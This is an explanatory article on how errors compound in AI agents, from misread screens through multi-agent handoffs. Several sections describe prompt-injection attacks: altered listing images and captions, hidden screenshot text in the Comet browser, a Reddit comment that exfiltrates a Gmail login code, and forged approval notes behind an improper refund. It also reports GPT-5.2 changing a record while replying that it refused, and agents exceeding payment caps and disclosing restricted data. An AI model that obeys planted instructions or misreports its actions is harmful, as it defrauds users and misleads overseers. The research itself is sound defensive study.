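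In one case from EspoCRM, a customer-relationship program, the agent understood its task and had the information it needed on screen after the fifth interaction, but it misread the page. It then saw several fresh views of the system without correcting its mistake. It also overlooked the key information on the final page and gave the wrong answer.

In another task, from the IT service program iTOP, the agent mistook one type of control for another and strayed from the procedure. GPT-4.1 misunderstood a third task from the start, based its later actions on that misunderstanding, and eventually repeated the same command so often that it reached the test's limit.

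Mo and colleagues describe these as examples of errors accumulating, but they don't count how many failures happened this way. Their breakdown of success by task length probably gives shares of all tasks, because the other agents' figures add up to their overall success rates. If so, GPT-4.1's drop from 34.0% to 2.7% on long tasks doesn't show how much harder those tasks were. In all 1,756 tasks, the agent only had to find information. An agent that misread a customer's record in the same way while editing it could have saved the mistake.

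### Whether one error makes the next more likely

Like a misread label, a black kettle in the basket leads to the wrong order even if the agent performs every remaining step correctly. Seeing its own mistakes may also make a model less accurate at whatever it does next. Correcting the basket would fix the order but not any such loss of accuracy.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to tell them apart. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which required no plan or outside knowledge. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an inherited mistake didn't count twice.

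Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, almost always got the first turn of the task right, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors after 15 turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes, then compared its accuracy at turn 100.

Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no mistakes, so the length of the conversation explains some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more mistakes to the history, an effect they call "self-conditioning". They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a record full of errors with more errors. Larger models were just as susceptible, but models that reason before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes.

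That would be reassuring for newer agents, most of which can reason before they act, but Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found an effect in reasoning models when the earlier mistake was a failed attempt at the same problem. They gave 11 models difficult problems, either alone or with one or two incorrect solutions, and told the models to check those solutions before producing their own. The incorrect solutions came from open models, so a model was often checking another model's mistake. The commercial models took only the mathematics tests, two of which are shown here.

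| Model | AIME 2025, alone | With one wrong solution | HMMT 2025, alone | With one wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 49.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

GPT-5 lost about 6 points on each of these tests but hardly changed on the 2024 versions. The two tests have only 13 and 21 problems, so differences of a few points may not mean much. The effect was much clearer in the smaller open models, and GPT-OSS-20B lost more than half its accuracy. Telling models that the solution was wrong didn't restore their scores on most tests. On a number puzzle where the researchers could compare methods, the new answers still had a similar structure to the wrong solution.

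The two studies probably differ because the mathematics test gives the model a method to copy, in the form of a failed solution to the same problem. In the adding task, last turn's wrong total has no bearing on the number that goes with the next word. A web agent's situation is more like the adding task when it moves to a new page, and more like the mathematics test when it retries a form that the site has rejected. The effect now looks small for strong reasoning models, though newer ones have come out since these tests. It could be large for the small, cheap models that a company might choose for routine work.

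Agents that use tools have the same problem when they retry a failed call. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models tend to repeat a call that has just failed. It also cites Yang's estimate, from software-repair tasks, that the error rate is 7.1 times higher when the failed attempt remains in the model's context than on a clean attempt.

A web agent's mistakes can change the outside world as well as its history, so deleting a failed attempt from the history doesn't necessarily undo its effects. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the experiments on self-conditioning used invented histories, with no outside world for the mistakes to affect. Its own experiment separated the record of an error from the error's lasting consequence, and removing the record hurt when the consequence remained. For example, if someone deletes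 the record of adding a black kettle, the kettle is still in the basket, and the agent may then add the white one and pay for both.

### Errors that agents correct themselves

Many mistakes go no further than the next step. In the phone tests, delayed and dropped taps did less damage to most agents than the other disturbances, because an agent that saw no change on the screen usually tapped again. Retrying is risky when the first tap worked but the page was slow to show it. Shao and colleagues warn that a stale screenshot can trigger redundant transactions. The shopper's agent, for example, could order a second kettle.

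An agent can recover from larger mistakes too. On the task where GPT-4.1 ended up repeating itself, the agent that Mo and colleagues trained also started badly, but changed its approach and finished correctly.

*When to Intervene?* (2026) examined pairs of errors within the same run to see whether recovering from one helped an agent recover from the next. Agents recovered on their own from 56.8% of the later errors. They recovered from 76.0% of those that were the same type as the earlier error and 47.5% of those that were a different type. These agents had already recovered once, so the rates may be too high for errors in general. An agent that recovered could still fail its task because of other errors in the run.

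Agents might recover more often if they checked for mistakes. Liu and colleagues had GUI-Owl-7B examine the screen before each action and check, among other things, whether its last action had worked. Failed tasks fell from 60 to 50 with disturbances and from 44 to 35 without them. The same model did the checking, so in those cases it could recognise the problem when prompted to check. A shopper's agent that checks the basket this way can swap the black kettle for the white one before it places the order. Afterwards, it has to cancel the order or arrange a return.

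## How manipulated images and text spread through an agent's components

The shopper's agent put a black kettle in the basket by accident. A seller could cause the same kind of mistake on purpose by changing the photo or description of their kettle so that the agent chooses it. This is a prompt injection, which is text or an image in the agent's input that the model obeys as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

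An attack succeeds only if it gets past every component between the page and the final click. A component that describes images may miss the change to the photo, the policy model may ignore the description, and an evaluator may reject the purchase.

### One altered listing on a test website

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) followed attacks through these components one at a time. They wrote 200 tasks for three test websites: a shop, a classified-ads site and a forum. Each task had a goal for the user and a different goal for the attacker, and a program checked whether the attacker had succeeded.

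Each attacker was an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who could change one image or one piece of text in their own listing but not other listings, the site's design or the agent itself. The changes to the image were too small for a person to notice, and the image took up less than 5% of the page. Some attackers wanted to mislead the agent about an item's price, colour or other details. Others wanted to make it do something, such as add the item to the basket or leave a comment.

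Each run started on the page with the altered listing, so the results apply to agents that have already encountered the attack. On the open web, many agents would never reach that page.

Altered text hijacked an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, in 40% of tasks, even though the tasks required the agent to look at the screenshot, which contradicted the text. The success of altered images depended much more on the agent's components.

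### How the graph tracks an attack

Agent Robustness Evaluation, a method from Wu and colleagues, represents an agent as a graph in which each node is a component and each edge carries one component's output to another. In one design, a separate model, the captioner, writes captions for the page's images and passes them to the policy model, which also receives the screenshot.

Every edge has a weight, λ (lambda), which is the highest attack success rate that the output on that edge could cause if no later component came under attack. To find it, the researchers consider what would happen if the next component followed the output perfectly. If that would achieve the attacker's goal, the output scores 1, and otherwise it scores 0. The weight is the average score over many runs:

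λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)]

Here c is an output on edge e, and AdvIn(c), its "adversarial influence", is the score of 1 or 0.

In the paper's example, 80% of captions direct the policy model toward the attacker's goal, so λ on the edge from the captioner to the policy model is 0.8. The policy model follows only half of these captions, so 40% of runs produce an action that could lead to the attacker's goal, and λ on the edge out of the policy model is 0.4. The first weight stays at 0.8 because a more obedient policy model would have followed all of those captions. The drop from 0.8 to 0.4 is the policy model's contribution to safety.

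An edge scores 0 in any run where the agent doesn't use it. If an evaluator accepts the first attempt 40% of the time, at most 60% of runs reach a second, so λ on the edge from the page to the second attempt can't exceed 0.6.

The weight depends only on that edge and what happens before it. Researchers can therefore measure a captioner once and reuse the result when they replace the policy model that comes after it. But λ accounts only for the attacker's chosen goal. If an altered photo confuses the agent into buying a kettle that neither the user nor the attacker wanted, the run scores 0.

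In the real tests, the altered image put the attacker's text into 92% of the captions, and the GPT-4o agent achieved the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks. The policy model therefore followed about a third of the attacked captions.

An agent with no captioner was harder to attack through images, and attacks succeeded 10% of the time. When GPT-4o wrote the captions itself, 38% of them helped the attacker and attacks succeeded 19% of the time. Developers add captioners to help agents understand pages, but here the captioner also made the agent easier to attack. Part of the difference arose because the researchers had access to the captioner's internal parameters but not to GPT-4o's.

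In a separate simulation, the attack's success rate ranged from 13% to 55%. It was highest when the image filled more of the screenshot and no other text described the item. This is worrying for service bots because customers often send a whole image with only a short complaint, though Wu and colleagues didn't test that case.

### Why an added check can help or harm

An evaluator should protect the shopper. In the design that Wu and colleagues tested, the evaluator judges whether the policy model's completed run met the user's goal. If the evaluator rejects the run, it writes an explanation and the policy model tries once more.

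The researchers also tested tree search, in which the policy model proposes several actions at each step. A value function, usually another model call, scores the actions, and the agent takes the highest-scoring one. The researchers gave each component either a clean caption or an attacked one, so they could attack the policy model and the value function separately.

| Components that received the attacked caption | Attack success with an evaluator | Attack success with tree search |
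|---|---|---|
| Policy model, with no check added | 31% | 31% |
| Policy model, but not the check | 25% | 26% |
| Policy model and the check | 36% | 38% |
| Only the check | 8% | 8% |

The clean evaluator rejected many of the hijacked runs, which cut the attack's success rate from 31% to 18%. Retries then raised the rate by 7 percentage points, because the policy model was still working from the attacked caption.

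When the evaluator also received that caption, it accepted slightly more hijacked runs, 21% of the total. It also rejected some runs in which the agent had done nothing wrong, which gave the attacker another chance on the second attempt. In 6% of runs, the evaluator's explanation steered the policy model toward the attacker's goal.

Tree search has a similar weakness because it evaluates actions that the policy model rated unlikely, and an attacked value function may score one of these highest. The attacker can then succeed even if the policy model never received the altered caption.

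These differences are small. With 200 tasks, 5 to 7 percentage points is only 10 to 14 tasks, and some of that could be chance. But the evaluator and the value function changed the results in the same direction in both conditions, and the evaluator's intermediate figures fit the explanation.

An evaluator for the returns bot would therefore be safer checking the refund against an order record the customer can't edit than rereading her photo.

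Chu (2026) reviews 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and claims more broadly that a defence at one component cannot detect an attack that passes through another. That seems too strong as a general rule, since the clean evaluator rejected some runs that began with an attacked caption because it had access to the resulting actions. The claim does fit a filter that inspects only text, which could not detect an altered photo.

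### The defences that the researchers tried

Wu and colleagues then tried to protect the agent that used the captioner. They instructed the policy model to trust the screenshot over the text and to ignore commands on the page, which didn't help. Telling it to stop as soon as it found a contradiction didn't help either. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text before the policy model read it lowered the attack success rate only from 31% to 27.5%.

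A more thorough check nearly eliminated the attack. GPT-4o captioned every image on the page separately, and its caption replaced the existing text whenever the two disagreed. This would take a lot of computation, because 70% of the pages had more than 10 images. An attacker who knew about the check could also target GPT-4o's captions instead. The researchers did not run that attack, but λ for those captions was 0.38 in the earlier test, so its success rate could be at most 38%.

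The choice of model mattered more than any of the instructions. The same captioner attack succeeded in 67% of tasks with GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, and 31% with GPT-4o. The researchers guess that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give untrusted input less authority than instructions from its user or operator. Other designs keep untrusted input away from the component that chooses actions.

### How often attacks succeed in 2026

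Those models are now old, and some newer ones resist injections much better. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The model's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection, including in browsers. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in the card's 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% with Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5.

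A score of zero is encouraging but not conclusive. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what agents encounter, the true rate could still be about 2%. The scenarios are also the developer's own, and attackers will look for others. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Results for Anthropic's earlier models show how much the number of attempts matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for that model, and VentureBeat, a technology news site, gives the system card's figures for the next one.

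| Model and test | One attempt | Ten attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% | – |
| Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | – | – | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, with safeguards | – | – | – | 57.1% |

If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The measured rate of 63% suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others. Still, a seller can revise a listing as often as they like, and one listing may reach thousands of agents. At a 1% success rate, about ten of every thousand agents that open the page would make a hijacked purchase.

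An agent's vulnerability also depends on where it works. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts with no safeguards in place. A web agent, by contrast, has to process page content written by strangers.

Safeguards outside the model can greatly reduce the success rate of attacks. Anthropic tested its browser agents with an adaptive automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Against Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded without safeguards and 1.4% with improved safeguards. For the smaller Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 13.8% to 1.9%, which is lower than the rate for Opus without safeguards. These rates count individual attacks, so they aren't comparable to those in the table, which count whether any of several attempts succeeded.

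The term "attack success rate" can cover different things. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) sent phone agents notifications claiming that their task was already finished. The highest attack success rate was 93%, though the models tested are now old. One agent fell for the message in 81% of tasks, but its task completion rate dropped by only one percentage point, so its attack success rate is a poor measure of the damage.

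Other developers publish less. VentureBeat compared their safety documents in spring 2026 and found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had an injection test only for connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. A company choosing between these models would need results from the same attacks run on all of them.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) make such a comparison in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, using simulated versions of common workplace software and websites. In their browser tasks, attacks planted in outside content or tools succeeded 4.5% of the time against an agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17.5% with GPT-5.5, 42.9% with GPT-5.4 and 62.2% with Gemini 3 Pro. The agents also ran in different harnesses, which may explain part of the gap. These results suggest that Opus 5's result of zero is a poor guide to how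 well other companies' agents resist attacks.

### Text hidden in a screenshot

Comet is a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in assistant that can act on websites for its user. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib reported in 2025 that the assistant could take instructions from text hidden in a screenshot. The user wouldn't see the text, so she would have no reason to distrust the screenshot. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, but they describe the problem as affecting AI browsers in general.

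The consequences depend on which accounts the user is logged in to. Willison's commentary *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* quotes the report's warning that just summarising a Reddit post could let an attacker steal money or private data from someone signed in to a bank or email account.

Brave's team had demonstrated a separate attack on Comet. Beebom's *Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions* describes how a malicious Reddit comment led the assistant to open the user's Gmail, find a one-time login code and post it in the comment box, where the attacker could read it. A user might legitimately ask for any one of these actions.

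Beebom reported that the repair was only partial. The screenshot attack is a second way to manipulate the same product, and a filter on web page text might not catch it. Limiting what the assistant can access would help in both cases. If it ran in a separate browser session with no logins, it might still follow the hidden instructions, but it couldn't open the user's email.

### Forged approvals in a customer-service system

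A service bot also reads text that other people wrote, including case notes and order details. Chen and colleagues built a simulated customer-service system in which a bot can look up accounts, issue refunds, grant store credit and send emails. The written policy limits goodwill credit to $100 per incident and requires the bot to refer refunds on orders over $1,500 to a manager.

In one test, a customer asked about a late order and requested a small courtesy credit. Someone had planted notes in the case file and the order data claiming that managers had already approved a much larger amount. A bot using Gemini 3 Pro looked up the order, read the notes, granted $325 and told the customer that an operations manager had approved the payment. The company's guidelines, which the bot could have retrieved, set a limit of $100, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused to exceed it.

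Gemini read the notes correctly but mistakenly treated them as proof of approval. The second note seemed to confirm the first, although both came from the attacker. The bot would need to check the approval somewhere only managers can write to.

The researchers tested six kinds of harm, including financial fraud, disclosure of personal data and false statements about company policy. In a direct attack, the customer is the attacker. In an indirect attack, such as the forged approvals, the customer's request is harmless, but the attacker has changed something else that the bot reads.

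| Model and harness | Ordinary tasks completed | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Direct attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 91.4% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 90.9% | 5.7% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 77.7% | 23.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenClaw | 89.1% | 51.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI Agents SDK | 91.3% | 53.9% | 70.2% |
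| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 89.7% | 54.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google ADK | 91.3% | 75.1% | 40.3% |

A company that tested only ordinary requests would see little difference between most of these bots. The table also shows that the harness matters, since direct attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded far more often in OpenClaw than in Claude Code. In OpenClaw, 50.0% of direct attacks on the newer GPT-5.5 succeeded.

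Unlike most of the other bots, Gemini did worse against indirect attacks than direct ones. It often refused malicious customers' requests before calling any tool. But when the request was harmless, Gemini started work and then readily followed instructions planted in its tool descriptions.

The rates don't predict how often a real company's bot would fail. Chen and colleagues developed the attacks against GPT-5.1 and kept ones that worked, so the attacks may work better against OpenAI's models than Anthropic's. The overall rates also give each kind of harm equal weight, though the rate for one kind appears to be based on only six indirect tasks.

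Combining entry points generally helped the attacker. Across all the bots, indirect attacks succeeded 24.1% of the time when they altered only the data that the bot read, 33.3% when they altered only its tool descriptions and 42.2% when they altered both. Changing a tool description usually requires more access than changing an order note, so the 24.1% figure is probably the most relevant to attacks by outsiders.

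Some agents refused a harmful request only after carrying it out. In a related test, GPT-5.2 added prohibited text to a customer's record and then told the attacker that it couldn't help. Anyone who read only the reply would count this as a successful refusal. Chen and colleagues suspect that the harness sends several tool calls together, which leaves the model little chance to consider each one.

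### Customers who ask for more than the policy allows

A dishonest customer can attack the bot through her own requests, without planting anything in the company's records. Chen and colleagues first stated each malicious goal to the bots openly. Of the six kinds of harm, only financial fraud succeeded, in 25% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 10% with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The same tool pays honest and fraudulent refunds, so the bot has to check the amount, the date and the policy to tell them apart. With more elaborate direct attacks, fraud succeeded 95% of the time against both GPT models in OpenAI's harness.

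Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested five models on 100 scripts in which a customer tries to talk a customer-service bot into a concession that its instructions forbid. The scripts covered ten kinds of service, including airlines, hotels, banks and shops. Two language models scored each reply from 0 to 5 for how far the bot had complied, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a success for the customer.

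Airline support complied with improper requests most often, in about 56% of cases, followed by the hotel front desk at 28%. The bank, the car dealer and the shopping hotline complied in roughly 13% to 17% of cases, and the health portal and second-hand marketplace in fewer. The most effective scripts split an improper request into parts that each looked harmless.

Success rates also differed by model. After adjusting for the type of service and the judge, Zhang estimated a rate of 26.5% against DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% against GPT-5, 14.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% against GPT-4o and 6.5% against Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o, so newer models aren't necessarily stricter.

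Each type of service had only one scenario, and the airline's may have been easier to exploit, so the results don't show that airlines have the weakest bots. The judges, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were also two of the models under test, so each scored some of its own replies.

The bots had no tools, and Zhang scored only their first reply. With tools and a longer conversation, a promised refund might have been blocked, or a bot that first refused might have given in. GPT-5.2's late refusal shows that what a bot says can also differ from what it does to the record. The results are best read as a measure of how easily a customer can get a bot to agree, which is only the first step toward an improper refund.

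### Forged photographs of damage

Customers can also support a false claim with an AI-generated picture. Suppose a customer receives an undamaged kettle, photographs it and has an image generator add a crack. The returns bot reads the genuine label correctly and opens the right order. It then describes the crack accurately, applies the returns policy, pays the refund and records that the kettle arrived damaged.

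The seed error is the bot's belief that the picture shows the real kettle, so a better image reader wouldn't help. If enough customers get refunds with misleading pictures, the company may conclude from its records that the kettles break in transit, and change its packaging or blame the courier.

A second photo from another angle might expose a careless forgery, but the customer can generate that one too. Better evidence would come from something she doesn't control, such as the returned kettle.

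A company could instead run a program to detect forged images, but its value depends on how common forgeries are. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of every 10,000 damage photos are forged, and that the program flags 90% of the forgeries and 5% of the genuine photos. It would flag 90 forgeries and 495 genuine photos, so about 85% of the flagged customers would be honest. If the bot automatically refused every flagged claim, the company would stop 90 improper refunds but also turn away 495 customers whose goods had arrived damaged.

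## How an error passes from one agent to the next

A company may split the returns bot's work among several agents. Suppose a triage agent talks to the customer and looks at her photos, a specialist decides whether the damage qualifies for a refund, a payments agent sends the money, and a reviewer checks the case before it closes. Each agent gets only the tools it needs, so only the payments agent can move money.

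Glare on the kettle's label again makes a 3 look like an 8, this time in the last digit of the order number. The triage agent writes "Order 4818, kettle, cracked on arrival". The specialist looks up 4818, finds a kettle order, and approves a refund, which the payments agent pays. The reviewer compares the payment with the triage agent's summary, finds that they match, and closes the case. The money goes to the wrong customer even though the last three agents all did their jobs correctly with the information they had.

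### What a handoff leaves out

The later agents couldn't notice the glare because the triage agent sent them a sentence instead of the photo. The sentence didn't mention any doubt about the last digit, or that the number came from the photo and wasn't typed by the customer. Similarly, an agent that receives only a summary of a phone call can't replay the audio.

*Visual Multi-Agent System* (2025) found that when agents describe images to one another in text, later agents progressively amplify one agent's visual error. The parts of the models' internal representations that best preserved the image gradually diminished as more agents took a turn. Its proposed remedy is to pass some of this visual information along with the text. A simpler option for a service desk is to attach the photo to the case, but this would help only if a later agent looked at it.

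Agents can drop uncertainty in the same way when they pass information on. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested ten models in simulated companies where agents with different roles and permissions share the work. In one case, a finance manager says in a meeting that he is inclined to support an 18% discount, but the pricing committee hasn't approved it. The agents summarise the meeting, update the customer database, write a forecast and email the customer.

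In this simulation, 94% of the first summaries misstated how certain the information was, but only 2% misstated whether anyone had approved the discount. The error about approval appeared in 29% of customer database entries, and the final email misinformed the customer about the discount's status in 38 of 150 runs. The agents seem to have left out the uncertainty first, which made it easier for a later agent to record a manager's opinion as a decision.

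The researchers also examined 100 logs from seven other multi-agent frameworks. Later agents repeatedly treated an earlier agent's error or uncertainty as an established fact or a completed step.

The receiving agent may also guess at missing information. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent without a departure airport or a cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive based at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city.

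### Three conditions that help errors spread

Reid and colleagues name three risk factors for cascading failures in a group of agents: the agents pass each other free-form text, they run on the same underlying model, and no agent checks the final result against the user's original request.

The case against free-form text has the most direct support. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested a chain in which one agent plans, another carries out the plan and a third criticises the result. Accuracy improved markedly when the agents used structured handoffs and kept records of who did what. Reid and colleagues also cite the experience of GitHub's engineers and a study in which miscoordination between agents accounted for about a third of failures. Both show that agents often misunderstand each other, but neither isolates free-form text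 as the cause.

A structured handoff is a form with fixed fields, such as the order number, the item and the amount. If the triage agent leaves a field empty, the next agent can ask for the missing information. But the form doesn't reveal a wrong value in the right format, such as order number 4818 instead of 4813. In the discount simulation, errors in the approval status most often began in a field of the customer database, which was already structured. To help the next agent catch such errors, the form would also need to record how certain the triage agent is and where the information came from.

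Reid and colleagues again cite Barrak on the missing final check. Barrak found that a flawed plan in the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and that later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. This is good evidence that a chain of agents rarely recovers from a bad start, but weaker evidence that a check against the original request would have prevented the failure, since the later agents might have missed the error anyway.

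The claim about shared models is based on an earlier report by the same group. Other researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes, but mostly on test questions rather than in chains of agents.

### Why agents built on the same model share blind spots

A reviewer that gets the photo may still read the same 8 if it runs on the same model as the triage agent, because both learned from the same examples and process the image in the same way. Different instructions could make the reviewer check more carefully, but wouldn't improve its ability to read images.

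Models from different developers also share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if each had picked at random from three wrong answers. The overlap was larger for models with the same developer or base architecture, and for more accurate models. A company that picks the two most accurate models for its triage agent and reviewer may therefore find their errors less independent than it expected.

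Some of this agreement comes from the questions. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the better models may choose the same wrong answer because it is closer to the truth than the others. But a reviewer faces the same practical problem either way.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily correct an error. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and those that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to tell which model to trust.

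The percentages come from text questions with a few fixed answers, so they may not apply to damage photos, which agents can misdescribe in many ways. Reading a blurred digit is closer to answering a multiple-choice question because only two or three digits are plausible.

Reid and colleagues cite evidence that language models tend to move toward the answer that other agents seem to agree on, even if it is wrong. They suggest hiding the agents' answers from one another until each has given its own. At the service desk, for example, the reviewer agent would read the order number from the photo before opening the triage agent's summary.

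### How often later agents correct a mistake

Passing work along a chain can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three agents write about ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and every earlier answer, then wrote its own version. The researchers split the answers into separate claims and scored each from 0 (fully supported by the evidence) to 1 (not supported at all).

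In the 250 chains with three agents, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first answer to 0.27 for the last. The researchers also tracked claims as they passed from one agent to the next.

| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| It became less wrong | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| The error stayed | 24.7% | 17.9% |
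| The error got worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| The next agent deleted it | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| A correct claim became wrong or disappeared | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Its meaning changed in another way | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Errors were much more likely to shrink than to grow, but factual accuracy fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%. Later agents removed some true statements along with the false ones.

Part of the improvement probably comes from the order of the models. GPT-5.3's average score exactly matches the average for first agents, and LLaMA-3-70B's matches the average for third agents. The main chains therefore seem to have always started with GPT-5.3 and, when they had three agents, ended with LLaMA, which may make fewer unsupported claims. In a separate test with the models in different orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had final scores of 0.33 and 0.34. Those are still better than the 0.42 it scored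 as the first agent, so later agents probably do correct errors, but by less than the main result suggests.

Errors are also harder to catch at a service desk than in these chains. A later agent can recognise a false claim about photosynthesis from its training, but it can't recognise a customer's wrong order number that way. The errors in these results arose naturally in the agents' answers. Jamshidi and colleagues describe an experiment with planted errors but report no separate results for it, so the study doesn't show what happens when a misread value enters at the start.

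### When agents notice a problem but don't fix it

Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, tested a sequence closer to that of a service desk, using 60 cases based on complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. One model, GLM-5.2, made a decision, audited it and then handled the escalation. Rahman ran each case with the original evidence and with three damaged versions: a summary that had lost details, a version with missing parts, and a version with contradictions.

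Each stage had to produce output in a format that the next program could read. When the evidence was damaged, 53% to 88% of outputs had the right format, depending on the stage and the kind of damage, but none met the study's standard for success. A check on format alone would have let the correctly formatted failures through.

Rahman calls it "false assurance" at the format level when an output is readable but fails the stage's real task. The term has a much narrower meaning in a separate rate for audits, which counts only correctly formatted audits in which the model's own output contained a marker for false assurance.

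| Damage to the evidence | Correctly formatted audits that flagged the damage | Audits marked as false assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Details lost in a summary | 48 of 48 | 3 (6.3%) |
| Missing parts | 41 of 41 | 2 (4.9%) |
| Contradictions | 52 of 52 | 1 (1.9%) |

The audits almost always seem accurate by this narrower measure. But the escalation stage recovered none of the 112 damaged cases for which it produced readable output. Noticing that a photo is missing doesn't restore the evidence, and Rahman didn't test whether fetching it or asking a person would have helped.

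The scoring could also count a sensible refusal to continue as a failure, because a stage succeeded only if it gave a positive judgment of validity. No person checked the model's labels, and the study covers a single run of one model. Even with the original evidence, only 42% to 52% of outputs had the right format. The study is more useful for showing that detection and recovery are separate tasks than for estimating how often either one fails.

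### Errors that later steps let through or stop

Agents can also cause a failure together without misreading anything. In another EAIR simulation, five service agents deal with the same customer at different times. Each can pay compensation up to its own limit, but the company also caps the customer's total. The agents exceeded this cap in 47 of 60 runs, even though they had a tool for checking earlier payments. Under stronger pressure to perform, they made larger payments and checked the history less often.

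A handoff can also lose the limits on what a customer or employee may see. In a third simulation, an employee asked one agent for information, and that agent relayed the question to a specialist agent with access to restricted records. The specialist disclosed restricted information in 73 of 90 runs, and the first agent passed it on to the employee in 70 of those. The three disclosures it stopped all involved the same model and the same type of case. The specialist never asked what the employee was allowed to see, although it could have.

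In the 30 runs about staff records, performance ratings reached the employee 21 times, but pay never did. The relay didn't necessarily catch the pay information, because the specialist may never have disclosed any.

Other results in EAIR give better evidence that later steps can stop an error. In 149 of 240 contract reviews (62%), the system routed the contract away from the reviewer who had access to the necessary policy. It tended to favour agents that claimed confidence over the one with the right evidence. Yet only six runs went wrong at every stage through to approval. In the discount simulation, the agents caught 60 of 96 handoff errors before they reached the customer.

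The difference may come from the agents' tasks. A relay only has to pass on an answer, so it has little reason to question it, whereas an agent that approves a contract or writes to a customer has to consider whether the information makes sense for that purpose. The simulations used different tasks, though, so they don't test this explanation directly.

Every model failed at least once in at least four of the five simulations, and no model was safest in all of them. Comparisons between models are unreliable because each had only 6 to 24 runs per simulation. The failure rates are also a poor estimate of how often real service desks fail, because the companies were invented and the researchers chose situations in which these failures could occur.

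Ma and colleagues then changed the workflows and ran them again. When the handoff included the employee's permissions along with the question, the employee still got an answer in all 20 runs but no longer received the specialist's restricted information. Across all five simulations, the original failure recurred in three of 100 runs, all in the discount case. The researchers tested these changes with only one model, but the results suggest that companies can prevent some failures by changing what a handoff contains, without waiting for a better model.

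### How the team's structure affects errors

The pattern of who passes messages to whom is called a topology. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of errors across different topologies as a contagion, and *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares several topologies in experiments. Agents that worked independently corrected none of each other's errors and amplified them by 4.6%. A coordinator compared the agents' reasoning before combining their answers and could correct contradictions. A hybrid topology with far more communication had almost twice the overhead of a simple coordinator but no significant advantage.

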